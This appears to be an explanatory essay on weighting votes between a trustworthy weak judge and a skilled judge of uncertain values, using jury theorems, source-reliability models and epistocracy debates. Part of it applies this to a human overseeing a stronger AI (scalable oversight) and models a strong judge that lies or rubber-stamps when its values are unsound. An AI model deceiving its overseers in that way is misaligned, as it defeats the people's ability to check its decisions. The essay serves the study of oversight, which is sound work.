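# Dividing decision weight between a trustworthy weak judge and a capable untrusted one

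## The two judges and the basic rule for weighting votes

In decision theory, a judge is any person, group or system whose opinion is used to make a decision. When several judges give opinions on the same question, someone must decide how much each one counts. This problem has a short, exact solution if the judges all want the same outcome and differ only in how often they are right. It is harder when the most skilled judge might want a different outcome.

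The smallest version of the hard case has two judges. The weak judge certainly has sound values but has limited skill. The strong judge is more skilled, but nobody is sure about its values. Letting the weak judge decide everything wastes the strong judge's skill, while letting the strong judge decide everything leaves no check on its decisions if its values turn out to be bad. We therefore need to work out how much say each should have.

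### Three cases

A company's board is a familiar example. Outside directors sit on it to look after the shareholders, but they usually know less about the business than the executives do. An executive who proposes buying a rival firm may understand far better than the outsiders whether the purchase will be profitable, but may also just want to run a bigger company. The finance economists Harris and Raviv modelled who should control the board, based on how much each side's information matters and how far the insiders' interests diverge from the shareholders'. They found that shareholders are sometimes better off when insiders have control, contrary to conventional wisdom. So the side with sounder values shouldn't always have control over the better-informed side, even when the only goal is to benefit the people those values serve.

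Or suppose a ruler wants the country to do well but can't follow the public accounts, while a minister can. The minister recommends a new tax. It may be a good tax, or it may enrich the minister's friends, and the ruler can't tell which from the accounts. The ruler has all the formal authority, but the right to refuse proposals helps only as far as the ruler can tell which ones to refuse.

The third case is a human overseeing an AI system that is better than the human at the task. AI researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) follows Bowman and colleagues (2022) in defining it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. In everyday use, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*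 (2026) points out. Several methods are meant to help that person, such as having two models argue opposite sides. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues tested oversight in four games in 2025, and in all four, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such methods in production.

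Each case is a choice between two options (buy or don't buy, tax or don't tax, accept or reject), and we assume that one of them is right by the standard of somebody with sound values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this assumption the controversial philosophical premise of this area of mathematics, because critics doubt that political and moral questions always have a correct answer. The mathematics requires only a standard that doesn't depend on how the group votes, such as "what serves the shareholders" or "what serves the country", provided that people fix its meaning beforehand.

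### Skill, trust, weight and decisive power

Four terms keep the problem tidy.

A judge's skill is the probability that it identifies the right option, written p_W for the weak judge and p_S for the strong one. A judge with a skill of .5 does no better than chance.

Trust, written t, is the probability that the strong judge's values are sound, so that it reports what it finds. Skill and trust are easy to confuse because people call an adviser "unreliable" both for making mistakes and for lying. More training may fix the mistakes, but it does not stop an adviser from lying and may make the lies more convincing.

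A judge's weight is the number that multiplies its vote before the votes are added up. Its decisive power is its ability to change the outcome. A judge can have a positive weight and no decisive power.

In the running example, the weak judge is right 70% of the time (p_W = .70). The strong judge can find the right answer 99% of the time (p_S = .99), and there is a 90% chance that its values are sound (t = .90). For simplicity, we first assume that the strong judge is fully trusted, so the two judges differ only in skill.

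### From one vote each to log-odds

The oldest result about pooling judgements is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. It applies to groups with an odd number of voters who vote independently and have the same chance, above one half, of being right. The theorem states that the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches 1 as the group grows.

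Majority accuracy rises quickly as voters are added. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, note that thirteen voters who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority more than 99% of the time. Giving each voter one vote suits Condorcet's case because his voters are all equally good, but equal votes are generally a mistake when skills differ.

Several people found the answer independently. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) derived it in economics, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. Lloyd Shapley had proved it in 1979, and it appears with examples in Shapley and Grofman (1984), *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*. Shapley and Grofman learned after the proof that engineers and computer scientists already knew the same mathematics as a theorem about pattern recognition and automata.

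The derivation needs nothing beyond Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Call the options A and B, and suppose that before anyone votes each is equally likely to be right. A voter with skill p now votes for A. If A is the right option, the probability of that vote was p. If B is the right option, the voter has made a mistake, and the probability of the vote was 1 − p. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of the vote:

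p / (1 − p)

A vote for A should multiply the odds on A by the ratio of the voter's skill to one minus that skill. A vote from someone with a skill of .9 multiplies the odds by .9/.1 = 9. At a skill of .6, the factor is only 1.5. A vote for B divides the odds on A by the voter's ratio.

Because the voters make their mistakes independently, the ratios multiply. Suppose one voter with a skill of .9 picks A and three voters with a skill of .6 pick B. The odds that A is correct are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), or about 2.67 to 1. So A has a probability of about .73 of being correct, even though three of the four voters picked B.

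The group should choose A whenever the odds on A come out above 1, and B whenever they come out below. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and "above 1" becomes "above 0". Each voter for A now adds a fixed amount to the total and each voter for B subtracts one. That amount is the natural logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, or log-odds for short:

w = ln( p / (1 − p) )

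So the best rule is a weighted vote, and each voter's weight is the log-odds of that voter's skill.

"Best" here means best among all possible rules, including rules that don't look like voting. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) shows why by pairing events that produce the same split. With three voters, one such pair is the event in which the first two are right and the third is wrong, and its mirror image, in which the third is right and the first two are wrong. The two events can't be told apart from the votes, so any rule that treats the options alike will get one of them right and the other wrong. The most a rule can do is side with the likelier event in every pair. Adding up the weights does this, because the difference between the two sides' weights is the logarithm of the ratio of the two events' probabilities.

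The table gives the weights for the skills used below. Shapley and Grofman describe the logarithms in their examples as natural, but the values they print are in base 10 (with an error in the last digit for .65), so the table includes both. The choice of base doesn't affect any decision, because changing it multiplies every weight by the same factor.

| Skill | Odds of being right | Weight (natural log) | Base-10 log |
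|---|---|---|---|
| .55 | 1.22 | .2007 | .0872 |
| .60 | 1.50 | .4055 | .1761 |
| .65 | 1.86 | .6190 | .2688 |
| .70 | 2.33 | .8473 | .3680 |
| .90 | 9 | 2.1972 | .9542 |
| .99 | 99 | 4.5951 | 1.9956 |

Above .5, equal gains in skill add increasingly more weight. Going from .60 to .70 adds about .44 to a voter's weight, while going from .90 to .99, a slightly smaller step, adds about 2.4. This is because weight depends on how rare the voter's mistakes are, and it goes to infinity as skill approaches 1. A voter who does no better than a coin flip gets a weight of zero. Someone who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, because the group does best by counting that vote as evidence for the opposite option.

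### How weak voters can help strong ones

Shapley and Grofman consider a group of five whose members are right with probabilities .9, .9, .6, .6 and .6. If one of the two best members decides alone, the group is right with probability .900. The probability is .877 under simple majority rule and .927 with a weighted vote.

Three people who are barely better than a coin flip can improve on someone who is right nine times in ten because of how the votes are weighted. The three weak members together weigh about 1.22 and a single strong member weighs about 2.20, so the weak members can never outvote the two strong ones when those two agree. But the strong members disagree 18% of the time. Since they are equally skilled, their votes then cancel, and the other three decide.

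When the two strong members disagree, a strong member who decides alone is right half the time. A majority of the three weak members is right in 64.8% of these cases. Letting the weak members decide them therefore raises accuracy by .18 × (.648 − .5), or about .027, from .900 to .927.

The two rules differ only when the strong members agree and all three weak members vote against them. Simple majority then follows the weak members. This gives the right decision when both strong members are wrong and all three weak ones are right, which has a probability of about .002. It gives the wrong decision when both strong members are right and all three weak ones are wrong, which has a probability of about .052. The difference of .050 accounts for the fall from .927 to .877 under simple majority.

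So weak voters help by breaking ties between stronger ones. A weak judge paired with a single strong judge can't help in this way, because there is no second strong judge to cancel the first one's vote.

Shapley and Grofman's examples with groups of three show that the best rule can change suddenly. When the members' skills are .55, .60 and .70, the best rule is to let the third member decide everything. The other two members' weights, .2007 and .4055, add up to .6062, which is less than the third member's .8473. Even when they both disagree with the third member, the third is more likely to be right. This rule has an accuracy of .700, compared with .673 for simple majority.

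If the first member's skill rises from .55 to .65, the two lighter weights add up to 1.0245, which is more than the heaviest weight, .8473. Any two members now outweigh the third, so the best rule changes from dictatorship to simple majority, which has an accuracy of .719.

The jump is less dramatic than it looks, as Shapley and Grofman remark, because the underlying weights change smoothly. A group of three has only a few different rules to choose from, so the best rule has to change at some point. A short calculation shows that this happens when the first member's skill is about .609. The dictator and the majority are equally accurate there, both at .700, so switching slightly late loses almost no accuracy.

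Comparing two voters' combined weight with a third's also works in larger groups. In *Are Two Better than One?*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan prove that adding two members to a group that decides by simple majority improves its accuracy if the newcomers' weights add up to more than the weight of any existing member. In their example, the existing members have a skill of .7 and the newcomers have skills of .6 and .65. The newcomers lower the average skill but raise the group's accuracy, whatever its size, because they affect the result only when the existing members are split as closely as possible and both newcomers side with the smaller camp.

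### Weight is fixed, power depends on the company

The formula for w depends only on the voter's own skill, not on the size of the group or anyone else's skill. Shapley and Grofman call this quite counterintuitive, given how much the best rule changed when one member of the trio improved. Grofman and colleagues connect it to the fact that the order in which evidence arrives doesn't affect the final probability. Each vote is a piece of evidence, and its strength depends on how often that voter is wrong.

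A voter's power can change even when their skill and weight don't. In the trio, the second member has a skill of .60 and a weight of .4055 both before and after the first member improves. Before the improvement, this voter can't affect any decision, and game theorists call such a voter a dummy. Afterwards, the same voter has as much power as anyone else in the group. The third member's skill and weight also stay the same, but this member goes from dictator to one voter among three.

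Very different weights can also describe the same rule. For the five-member group, Shapley and Grofman list several sets of weights that produce identical decisions in every case. One gives the strong members .26 each and the weak members .16 each. Another gives the strong members .47 each and the weak members .02 each. The weak members have as much influence under the second set as under the first, because the same combinations of voters can win.

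One way to measure a member's power is to count how often their vote would change the result. The other four members can vote in sixteen different ways. Under either set of weights, a weak member's vote changes the result in four of the sixteen, and a strong member's vote does so in eight. Under simple majority, the count would be six for everyone. This count is a much better guide to whether a committee member matters than the official weights are.

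Many other sets of weights do as well as log-odds weights, but each works only for a particular group. Shapley and Grofman point out that log-odds weights, up to a common scaling factor, are the only ones that can be assigned to each person once and then used in any group.

When two judges vote on a yes-or-no question and the larger total weight wins, the only thing that matters about their weights is which is larger. In the running example, still assuming complete trust, the weak judge weighs .85 and the strong judge 4.60. They disagree about 30% of the time, and the strong judge wins every disagreement. The weak judge has about 16% of the total weight but no power over the decision. Splitting the weight 60 to 40 or 99 to 1 in the strong judge's favor would lead to the same decisions.

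The weak judge's vote still carries information, although it isn't enough to overturn the strong judge's answer. If the two agree, the odds that they are right are 231 to 1, a probability of about 99.6%. If they disagree, the strong judge's answer is right with a probability of about 97.7%. An error is therefore about five times as likely when they disagree, which is useful to know when deciding whether to run a further check.

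Enough weak judges could outweigh the strong one. Five of them, each with a skill of .70 and making independent mistakes, have a combined weight of 4.24, less than the strong judge's 4.60. A sixth brings the total to 5.08, so if all six oppose the strong judge, the group should follow them. Even then, the odds that they are right are only about 1.6 to 1, and the situation is so rare that adding all six raises the group's accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points. Independent weak judges can in principle overrule a very skilled judge, but there is hardly any reason to want that if the skilled judge is trustworthy.

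### What the rule takes for granted

The rule's most demanding assumption is independence. Theorists usually also assume that both options are equally likely at the start, but Berend and Kontorovich consider only independence truly restrictive. A secret ballot doesn't guarantee independence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes because they saw the same misleading evidence or learned the same faulty method. When errors tend to coincide in this way, multiplying the likelihood ratios counts some of the evidence twice.

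The rule also assumes that each voter's skill is known, and that a voter is equally likely to be right whether the correct answer is A or B. In practice, people have to estimate skill from a track record, and when a voter has rarely or never been caught in a mistake, a small change in the estimate can change the log-odds a lot.

The assumption that both kinds of error are equally bad is easier to drop. If wrongly approving something is worse than wrongly rejecting it, or if one option was more likely to be correct before anyone voted, the group should require a larger margin before choosing the riskier or less likely option. The weights stay the same. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* shows that this structure is quite general. The best procedure still adds up log-likelihood ratios even when judges report degrees of belief instead of votes.

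Lastly, the votes have to be honest. This is a mild requirement for people with a common goal, provided the weights are right. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, prove that under the best weighted rule no member can improve the result by voting against their own judgement while the others vote honestly. The proof is that if voting this way did help, building it into the rule would produce a better rule, which is impossible because the rule was already the best one.

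When votes are weighted wrongly, honest voting can lead to worse decisions even if all the members want the same outcome. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich describe a committee of two in which one member is always right and the other almost always. One of the two options is slightly more likely beforehand to be correct. Each member has one vote, and the committee breaks ties in favor of the likelier option. The less skilled member can make the committee infallible by always voting for the less likely option, whatever the evidence suggests. That option wins if the expert also votes for it, and otherwise the tie-break selects the expert's choice. This gives the expert all the power, as the voting rule should have done.

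All of this assumes that the members want the same thing. Nitzan and Paroush open by describing voters who have "identical objectives" and differ only in their ability to find the right course of action. One of their examples is a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments. If the head of marketing is secretly working for a competitor, the proof that members do best by voting honestly no longer covers that person, however good their past judgement. The strong judge may be in the same position. Its vote multiplies the odds by 99 only if it votes for what it finds, and in the running example there is a one in ten chance that its values are unsound.

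## How distrust lowers the strong judge's weight

A judge can be wrong because it failed to find the right answer, or because it found the answer but withheld it. The weights so far account only for the first kind of error, since they assume every judge reports what it finds.

*Finding the Epistocrats* (Kogelmann, 2022) retells an example from the philosopher Jason Brennan, who defends giving better-informed citizens more political power. Brennan describes five juries that no defendant should have to face. The first ignores the evidence, the second reasons about it irrationally and the third can't follow it. The fourth convicts because it dislikes people of the defendant's race or religion, and the fifth has taken a bribe. The first three juries fail in skill and the last two in values.

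### Effective accuracy

To put both kinds of error into one weight, we need an assumption about what an unsound judge does. The gloomiest is that it wants the wrong option to win every time, so it reports the opposite of whatever it finds. Its report can then be right in two ways. Either the judge is sound and has found the right answer, or it is unsound and has missed the right answer, so that its lie happens to be true. If skill is the same in both cases, adding the two probabilities gives the effective accuracy, e:

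e = t·p_S + (1 − t)(1 − p_S)

In the running example, the four possibilities have these probabilities:

| | Finds the right answer | Misses the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound values | .891 (report is right) | .009 (report is wrong) |
| Unsound values | .099 (report is wrong) | .001 (report is right by accident) |

The strong judge's report is right with probability .892. This gives the judge a weight of 2.11 (the log-odds of .892), less than half the 4.60 it would have if we trusted it completely. It now takes three agreeing weak judges to outweigh it, down from six.

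The strong judge's report is wrong 10.8% of the time, and lying accounts for 9.9 of those percentage points, so more skill raises its weight only slightly. Halving the rate at which it misses the answer, from 1% to 0.5%, raises the weight from 2.11 to 2.15, while halving the chance that its values are unsound, from 10% to 5%, raises it to 2.77.

### The limit that trust sets

If the strong judge never misses anything, p_S is 1 and the formula reduces to e = t. Its weight is then the log-odds of trust, which is 2.20 at t = .90. No amount of skill can raise the weight above this limit, and a skill of .99 already gives 96% of it. Extra skill makes the reports better if the judge is sound and worse if it is unsound, so when skill is near 1, the main remaining doubt is whether the judge is sound.

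Some rearranging makes the relation between skill and trust clearer. For any probability p, the quantity 2p − 1 is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for certainty. In these terms the formula becomes

2e − 1 = (2t − 1)(2p_S − 1)

In the example, .80 × .98 = .784, which gives e = .892 again. When both factors are positive, their product can't exceed either one, so the judge's weight can't exceed the lower of the log-odds of its skill and the log-odds of its trust. The formula is also symmetrical, so a judge with a skill of .90 and a trust of .99 would have the same weight as the strong judge, though its mistakes would mostly be honest ones.

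At a trust of .50, the strong judge's weight is zero, however skilled it is. Below .50 the weight is negative, and more skill makes it more negative. If trust were .10, the weight would be −2.11, and the best policy would be to do the opposite of what the judge recommends, at least until it noticed and changed its answers. Adding a second strong judge with the same values would not raise the limit, because if one is unsound, so is the other.

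### Judges that are unsound in other ways

Few advisers want the wrong answer every time. An unsound judge might simply not care and answer at random, in which case its reports are right half the time:

e = t·p_S + (1 − t)/2

This gives an effective accuracy of .941 and a weight of 2.77. As skill approaches 1, e approaches (1 + t)/2, or .95, and the weight approaches 2.94. Someone who answers at random is right half the time, so a 10% chance of a random answerer lowers effective accuracy exactly as much as a 5% chance of a systematic liar.

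The executive who wants to run a bigger company recommends every purchase, good or bad. If the purchase is good, a "yes" can come from a sound judge who is correct or from an unsound one, so its probability is .891 + .100 = .991. If the purchase is bad, the probability of a "yes" is .009 + .100 = .109. A "yes" from the strong judge therefore multiplies the odds that the purchase is good by .991/.109, or about 9.

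Only a sound judge answers "no". A "no" has a probability of t·p_S when the purchase is bad and t(1 − p_S) when it is good. Trust cancels out of the ratio, which leaves p_S/(1 − p_S), or 99, so a "no" is just as credible as it would be from a judge we trusted completely. Even at t = .10, a "no" multiplies the odds that the purchase is bad by 99, while a "yes" multiplies the odds that it is good by only 1.1. Directors who suspect that their chief executive will recommend any purchase can still rely on advice against one.

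The general rule can account for this, but the simple rule of one weight per judge can't. Dietrich attaches the weight to the input rather than the person, so a judge's "yes" and "no" may count differently. Here a "yes" adds 2.21 and a "no" subtracts 4.60. If both options are equally likely beforehand, this judge's overall accuracy is .941, the same as that of the judge that answers at random when unsound. Giving all its votes the weight for that accuracy, 2.77, would count each "yes" too much and each "no" too little.

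The next table shows the strong judge's weight at different levels of skill, with trust fixed at .90 except in the second column.

| Skill | Full trust | Opposite when unsound | Random when unsound | "Yes", if it always approves when unsound | "No", from the same judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .70 | .85 | .66 | .75 | .68 | .85 |
| .90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.82 | 1.57 | 2.20 |
| .99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 2.77 | 2.21 | 4.60 |
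| .999 | 6.91 | 2.19 | 2.93 | 2.29 | 6.91 |
| 1 | no limit | 2.20 | 2.94 | 2.30 | no limit |

Effective accuracy is lowest when an unsound judge lies systematically, because a judge can't be reliably wrong more often than it can find the right answer. So .892 is a cautious estimate to use when we don't know how an unsound judge would behave.

### Models of source reliability

Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how much to believe what other people tell us. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, begin with Anna, who sees a distant acquaintance claim online that vaccines cause autism. Anna thinks this is false, so she should trust the acquaintance less. But if she had considered this person very reliable, she should also become a little less sure of her own view. The two most prominent models make both adjustments together.

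In the first, by Bovens and Hartmann (2003), a reliable source is never wrong, and an unreliable one answers at random, saying "yes" with a probability of a. This is the strong judge with perfect skill. If t is the probability that the source is reliable, its "yes" multiplies the odds by

(t + (1 − t)a) / ((1 − t)a)

At t = .90, the factor is 19 when a = .5, which matches the limit for a judge that answers at random when unsound. When a = 1, the factor is 10, the limit for a judge that always says "yes" when unsound. If an unsound judge says "yes" only 10% of the time (a = .1), the factor rises to 91. The factor therefore depends on how likely an unsound judge is to give this particular answer.

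In the second model, by Olsson (2011), a source's reliability can take any value from 1, for a source that is always right, to 0, for one that is always wrong, whether it lies or is just faulty. Merdes and colleagues give the example of a measuring instrument with the ends of its scale swapped, which shows "hot" when it is cold. A listener who is unsure of a source's reliability updates on its report using the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If the listener gives a 90% chance to a reliability of .99 and a 10% chance to a reliability of .01, the average is .892. Effective accuracy is the mean of Olsson's distribution when there are only two possible kinds of judge.

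A listener who allows for liars and starts with a firm opinion may decide that an honest source is a liar and then count its reports as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Merdes and colleagues point out that if systematic liars are rare, leaving them out of the model may make a listener's beliefs more accurate.

In both models, a surprising report also lowers trust in its source. Suppose we think a proposal has only a 10% chance of being good, and a strong judge of the Bovens–Hartmann kind, with t = .90 and a = .5, approves it. The probability that the proposal is good rises to .68, and the probability that the judge is reliable falls to .64. This is the correct response to a single report, but it makes it hard to learn from a much better judge, who will often approve proposals that look bad to a weaker one. The weak judge will trust the strong judge less in exactly those cases where the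 strong judge has noticed something it missed. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the basic problem of learning from a source whose reliability we can't establish independently.

### Planning for the worst

Someone who can't defend a specific level of trust may prefer to assume the worst. Guo and Kong (2025) take this approach in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*. Their opening example is a panel of five judges scoring an athlete, where some judges may have taken bribes to push the score up or down. In the model, n equally skilled experts answer "yes" or "no", but k of them are adversaries who know the truth, see the honest experts' reports and can work together. The honest experts' errors may be correlated in any way.

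The person choosing the rule knows k but not who the adversaries are, and wants to minimise worst-case regret. Regret is the extra loss compared with someone who sees only the honest reports and knows exactly how the honest experts' errors are related.

The best rule depends on how we measure loss. The output is a number between 0 and 1, and the truth is either 0 or 1. Under absolute loss, the distance between the output and the truth, the best rule is a truncated mean, which discards the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. With one adversary among five experts (k = 1), four "yes" reports and one "no" give an output of 1, while three "yes" and two "no" give 2/3.

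The truncated mean discards reports because k adversaries can produce up to k false reports for either side, so k or fewer "yes" reports might all be lies. It averages the rest because nobody knows how the honest errors cluster. The experts' accuracy determines the average number of "yes" reports in each state of the world, but not how the number varies around that average. When the output rises linearly with the number of "yes" reports, the expected absolute loss depends only on the average, so no pattern of clustering can make it worse. Guo and Kong then construct a case in which no rule has less regret than the truncated mean, which proves that it is optimal.

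Squared loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The best rule for it is also a sloping line with flat ends, but the ends stop short of 0 and 1. Setting them requires knowing the experts' accuracy and how likely each option was beforehand.

These results hold only if adversaries are a small enough share of the panel. Under Guo and Kong's formula for absolute loss, the limit is two sevenths, or about 29%, if the options are equally likely and each honest expert is right 70% of the time. Above that limit, the best rule ignores every report. If one expert in five is an adversary, the worst-case regret is .40, compared with .30 when every expert is honest and .50 when the rule ignores every report. Adding experts doesn't help if the share of adversaries stays the same.

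A panel of two with one possible adversary is well past the limit, but we at least know which judge is suspect. Planning for the worst then means ignoring the strong judge and following the weak one, who is right 70% of the time. If a trust of .90 is correct, following the strong judge is right 89.2% of the time. The worst-case rule therefore gives up 19 percentage points of expected accuracy to guarantee that decisions will still be right 70% of the time, instead of 1%, if the strong judge is a liar.

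That may be worthwhile when a liar could do great harm, but the rule can be too cautious. Guo and Kong tested their rule on 100 image classifiers with adversaries added. Plain averaging did better than the rule when there were only a few adversaries and they answered at random. Guo and Kong leave to future work the case of experts who, like the strong judge, tell the truth with some probability.

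### Mill's extra votes and Estlund's objection

John Stuart Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) proposed that everyone should have a vote and that educated people should have more than one. Mill argued that if two people are equally virtuous, the more knowledgeable one's opinion is worth more, and if they are equally intelligent, the more virtuous one's is. He doesn't say whose opinion is worth more when one person is more knowledgeable and the other is more virtuous, which is the hard case here.

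Mill rejected wealth as the test for extra votes, except as a stopgap. He preferred university degrees, membership of a profession or several years of success in a demanding job, along with voluntary examinations that even the poorest citizen could take. *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues, against many interpreters, that he meant plural voting to be permanent.

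He also argued that the educated must never have enough votes to outweigh everybody else, because they would then pass laws to benefit their own class. He wanted each group to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason."

Suppose a town has 10 educated voters and 90 others. If everyone has one vote and the educated all agree, they need 41 of the others to win. With three votes each, they need only 31. Mill's limit would allow them up to eight votes each, because they would still need some of the others to win. The limit works because the other voters can disagree among themselves. But in a group of two, a strong judge with less weight than the weak one can never change the outcome.

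In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), David Estlund accepts that education helps people govern well but denies that this justifies giving educated people extra votes. (Epistocracy means rule by those who know.) His demographic objection is that educated people may be more likely than others to have traits that damage their judgement enough to cancel the benefit. For example, if people who sought education were more racist than average and remained so afterwards, giving them more votes could make decisions worse.

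One could try to correct for this by giving extra votes only to a subset of the educated that matches the whole population in race, class and gender. Estlund replies that some biases can't realistically be measured, and there may be others nobody has thought of. He suggests that perhaps the educated are also more sexually frustrated and would govern like puritans.

Distrust doesn't require bad intentions. Estlund assumes for the sake of argument that everybody means well, but a group's sincere opinions can still favour its own interests if those interests are unusual. When setting weights, this bias is more a problem of trust than of skill, because more education won't necessarily remove it.

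Under the log-odds approach, putting a 10% doubt into the formula for e reduces a judge's weight but doesn't eliminate it. Estlund holds that political power needs a justification that no reasonable citizen could reject, so any reasonable doubt rules out the extra votes entirely. That standard suits a state claiming authority over its citizens, but it seems too strict for a board choosing how far to rely on an adviser, since every adviser is open to some reasonable doubt.

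Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021), strengthen the objection by treating it as selection bias. Statins lower the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people already at risk. Similarly, knowledge can improve everyone's voting even if knowledgeable people still vote worse than others.

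Suppose, with invented numbers, that knowledge raises anyone's chance of voting correctly by ten percentage points. If the people who seek it out are mostly committed partisans who would otherwise be right 50% of the time, their accuracy rises to 60%. People with no strong party loyalty might be right 65% of the time without studying anything. Ingham and Wiens conclude that we have no reason to expect a more knowledgeable electorate to choose better, which is a weaker claim than that it would choose worse.

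### How defenders of epistocracy reply

In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018), Brennan argues that the objection fails. One of his reasons, as Ingham and Wiens report it, is that people don't generally vote in their own interest, so voters with extra power wouldn't use it for their own group. Ingham and Wiens reply that bias needn't be selfish. Members of a minority may distrust a party because of its racist past, and that party may be the worse choice this time for unrelated reasons. A test that mostly selects members of the majority would then remove votes for the better party, even though nobody had voted selfishly.

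Brennan also applies the objection to democracy. In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), he notes that advantaged citizens vote at higher rates in existing democracies, even where voting is compulsory. He ranks eight systems by how much extra influence they give the advantaged. Two kinds of epistocracy give them the least, but Mill's plural voting ranks seventh, worse than universal suffrage with either compulsory or voluntary voting. On this measure, Brennan's defence of epistocracy doesn't extend to plural voting, the version Estlund was attacking.

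The first of Brennan's two favoured systems uses surveys to estimate how the public would vote if it were fully informed, correcting for demographic differences. Ingham and Wiens reply that statisticians can correct only for traits they can observe, which leaves out traits like ambition and partisan zeal.

The second picks citizens by lottery and trains them before they vote. Ingham and Wiens accept that this avoids selection bias if everyone picked takes part, the training works and all of them are then allowed to vote. But in one version Brennan also requires them to pass a test, and the people who pass may differ in more than knowledge from those who fail.

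Gibbons (2025) takes the symmetry further in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, arguing that if hidden biases could cancel the benefits of knowledge, they could also cancel whatever advantages less knowledgeable voters are supposed to have. The objection would then count equally against moving from democracy to epistocracy and from epistocracy to democracy. Estlund, and Ingham and Wiens, accept that their arguments don't establish equal voting.

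This is a good reply when we are comparing two electorates and can't vouch for either. It has less force in the two-judge problem, where we assume the weak judge's values are sound. That assumption may not hold in real cases. Outside directors, for example, can have loyalties of their own. If we are unsure of both judges, we should discount both.

### Whether one number can express trust

If we know how an unsound judge would behave, one number for trust is enough for a single decision, even if we are unsure of that number. If trust t is equally likely to be .80 or 1.00, the effective accuracy e is the same as at .90, because e changes linearly with t.

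Over many decisions, two judges with the same average accuracy can carry very different risks. Compare the version of the strong judge that lies whenever it is unsound with an honest judge whose skill is .892. Over ten independent decisions, each gives about nine right answers on average. The honest judge gets more than half of them wrong in about one run in 4,400. The strong judge does so in about one run in ten, because if its values are unsound, it lies every time. Anyone who could survive one bad decision but not six should treat these two judges very differently.

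Trust also varies with the question. Ingham and Wiens would let engineers choose between two bridge designs, because the ways engineers differ from other people mostly don't affect which design they would pick. But they would exclude an engineer with a financial interest in one of the designs.

Suppose an executive, if unsound, would lie only about acquisitions, which make up a tenth of the decisions. Averaged over all decisions, the executive's effective accuracy is about .98, which gives a weight of 3.90. The right weight is 4.60 for ordinary business and 2.11 for acquisitions, so using the average gives the executive's advice too much weight on acquisitions, where it is least reliable.

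It is also hard to estimate how trustworthy a judge is. Kogelmann points out that an examination can test knowledge and reasoning but not whether people are motivated to do what is right, because those who aren't would lie. Outward signs of good character are not much more reliable. In the United States, people who give to charity may be generous or may want the tax deduction.

A range for trust may be easier to defend than an exact figure. If we believe only that trust lies between .80 and .95, and assume that an unsound judge always lies, the strong judge's weight lies between 1.35 and 2.77. The weak judge's weight is .85, so the strong judge wins a single vote between the two at every value in that range.

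## When the weak judge can change the decision

In the running example, the decision follows the strong judge whenever the two disagree. Any compromise that gives the weak judge some influence makes decisions worse, as long as the judges only vote yes or no and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

### Two votes leave nothing to divide

Suppose the two options are equally likely to be right before the judges answer. When the judges agree, the best rule accepts their answer, since each is right more than half the time. Sensible rules can therefore differ only in how they settle disagreements. Let q be the share of disagreements in which a rule follows the weak judge.

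Moving a disagreement from the strong judge to the weak one helps if only the weak judge is right and hurts if only the strong judge is right. The second situation is more common than the first by exactly e − p_W, because the cases in which both are right count equally towards each judge's accuracy and cancel. The accuracy of the rule is therefore

e − q(e − p_W)

This falls in a straight line from .892, when the strong judge wins every disagreement, to .70, when the weak judge does. Settling disagreements by coin toss gives .796, the average of the two, and Ben-Yashar and Nitzan derive the same average for any pair that splits its ties evenly. A straight line has its highest point at one end, so no split does better than letting the strong judge win every disagreement. This holds whether or not the judges' errors are independent.

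Which end is higher depends on the trust, t. If an unsound judge always lies, the two judges are equally accurate when t is about .704, so the strong judge should have all the power at .71 and none at .70. A small error in estimating trust near this point matters little, because picking the wrong judge there lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Adding enough other voters could let the weak judge change some decisions. With only two judges, the weak one can do so only if it can express how sure it is or if one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

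### Confidence that varies from case to case

Ben-Yashar and Danziger point out in *When Is Voting Optimal?* (2014) that a person who must vote yes or no casts the same vote when 51% sure as when 99% sure. They propose asking each judge for a probability. If the options are equally likely beforehand, the group turns each probability into odds and multiplies the odds together. If mistakes in both directions are also equally bad, it picks whichever option the result shows is more likely.

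They prove that fixed weights are guaranteed to match this rule only if each judge's confidence takes at most two values, such as 70% for A and 70% for B. If judges may abstain, the limit is three.

Their proof uses a pair of judges. For example, one judge might always be 75% sure of its answer, while the other is 90% sure in some cases and has no idea in the rest. The first should decide when the second has no idea. But the second still has to vote, and its guess looks the same as a vote backed by 90% confidence. Any fixed rule for combining the votes will therefore get some cases wrong that the judges' actual opinions would have settled correctly. Letting the second judge abstain solves the problem.

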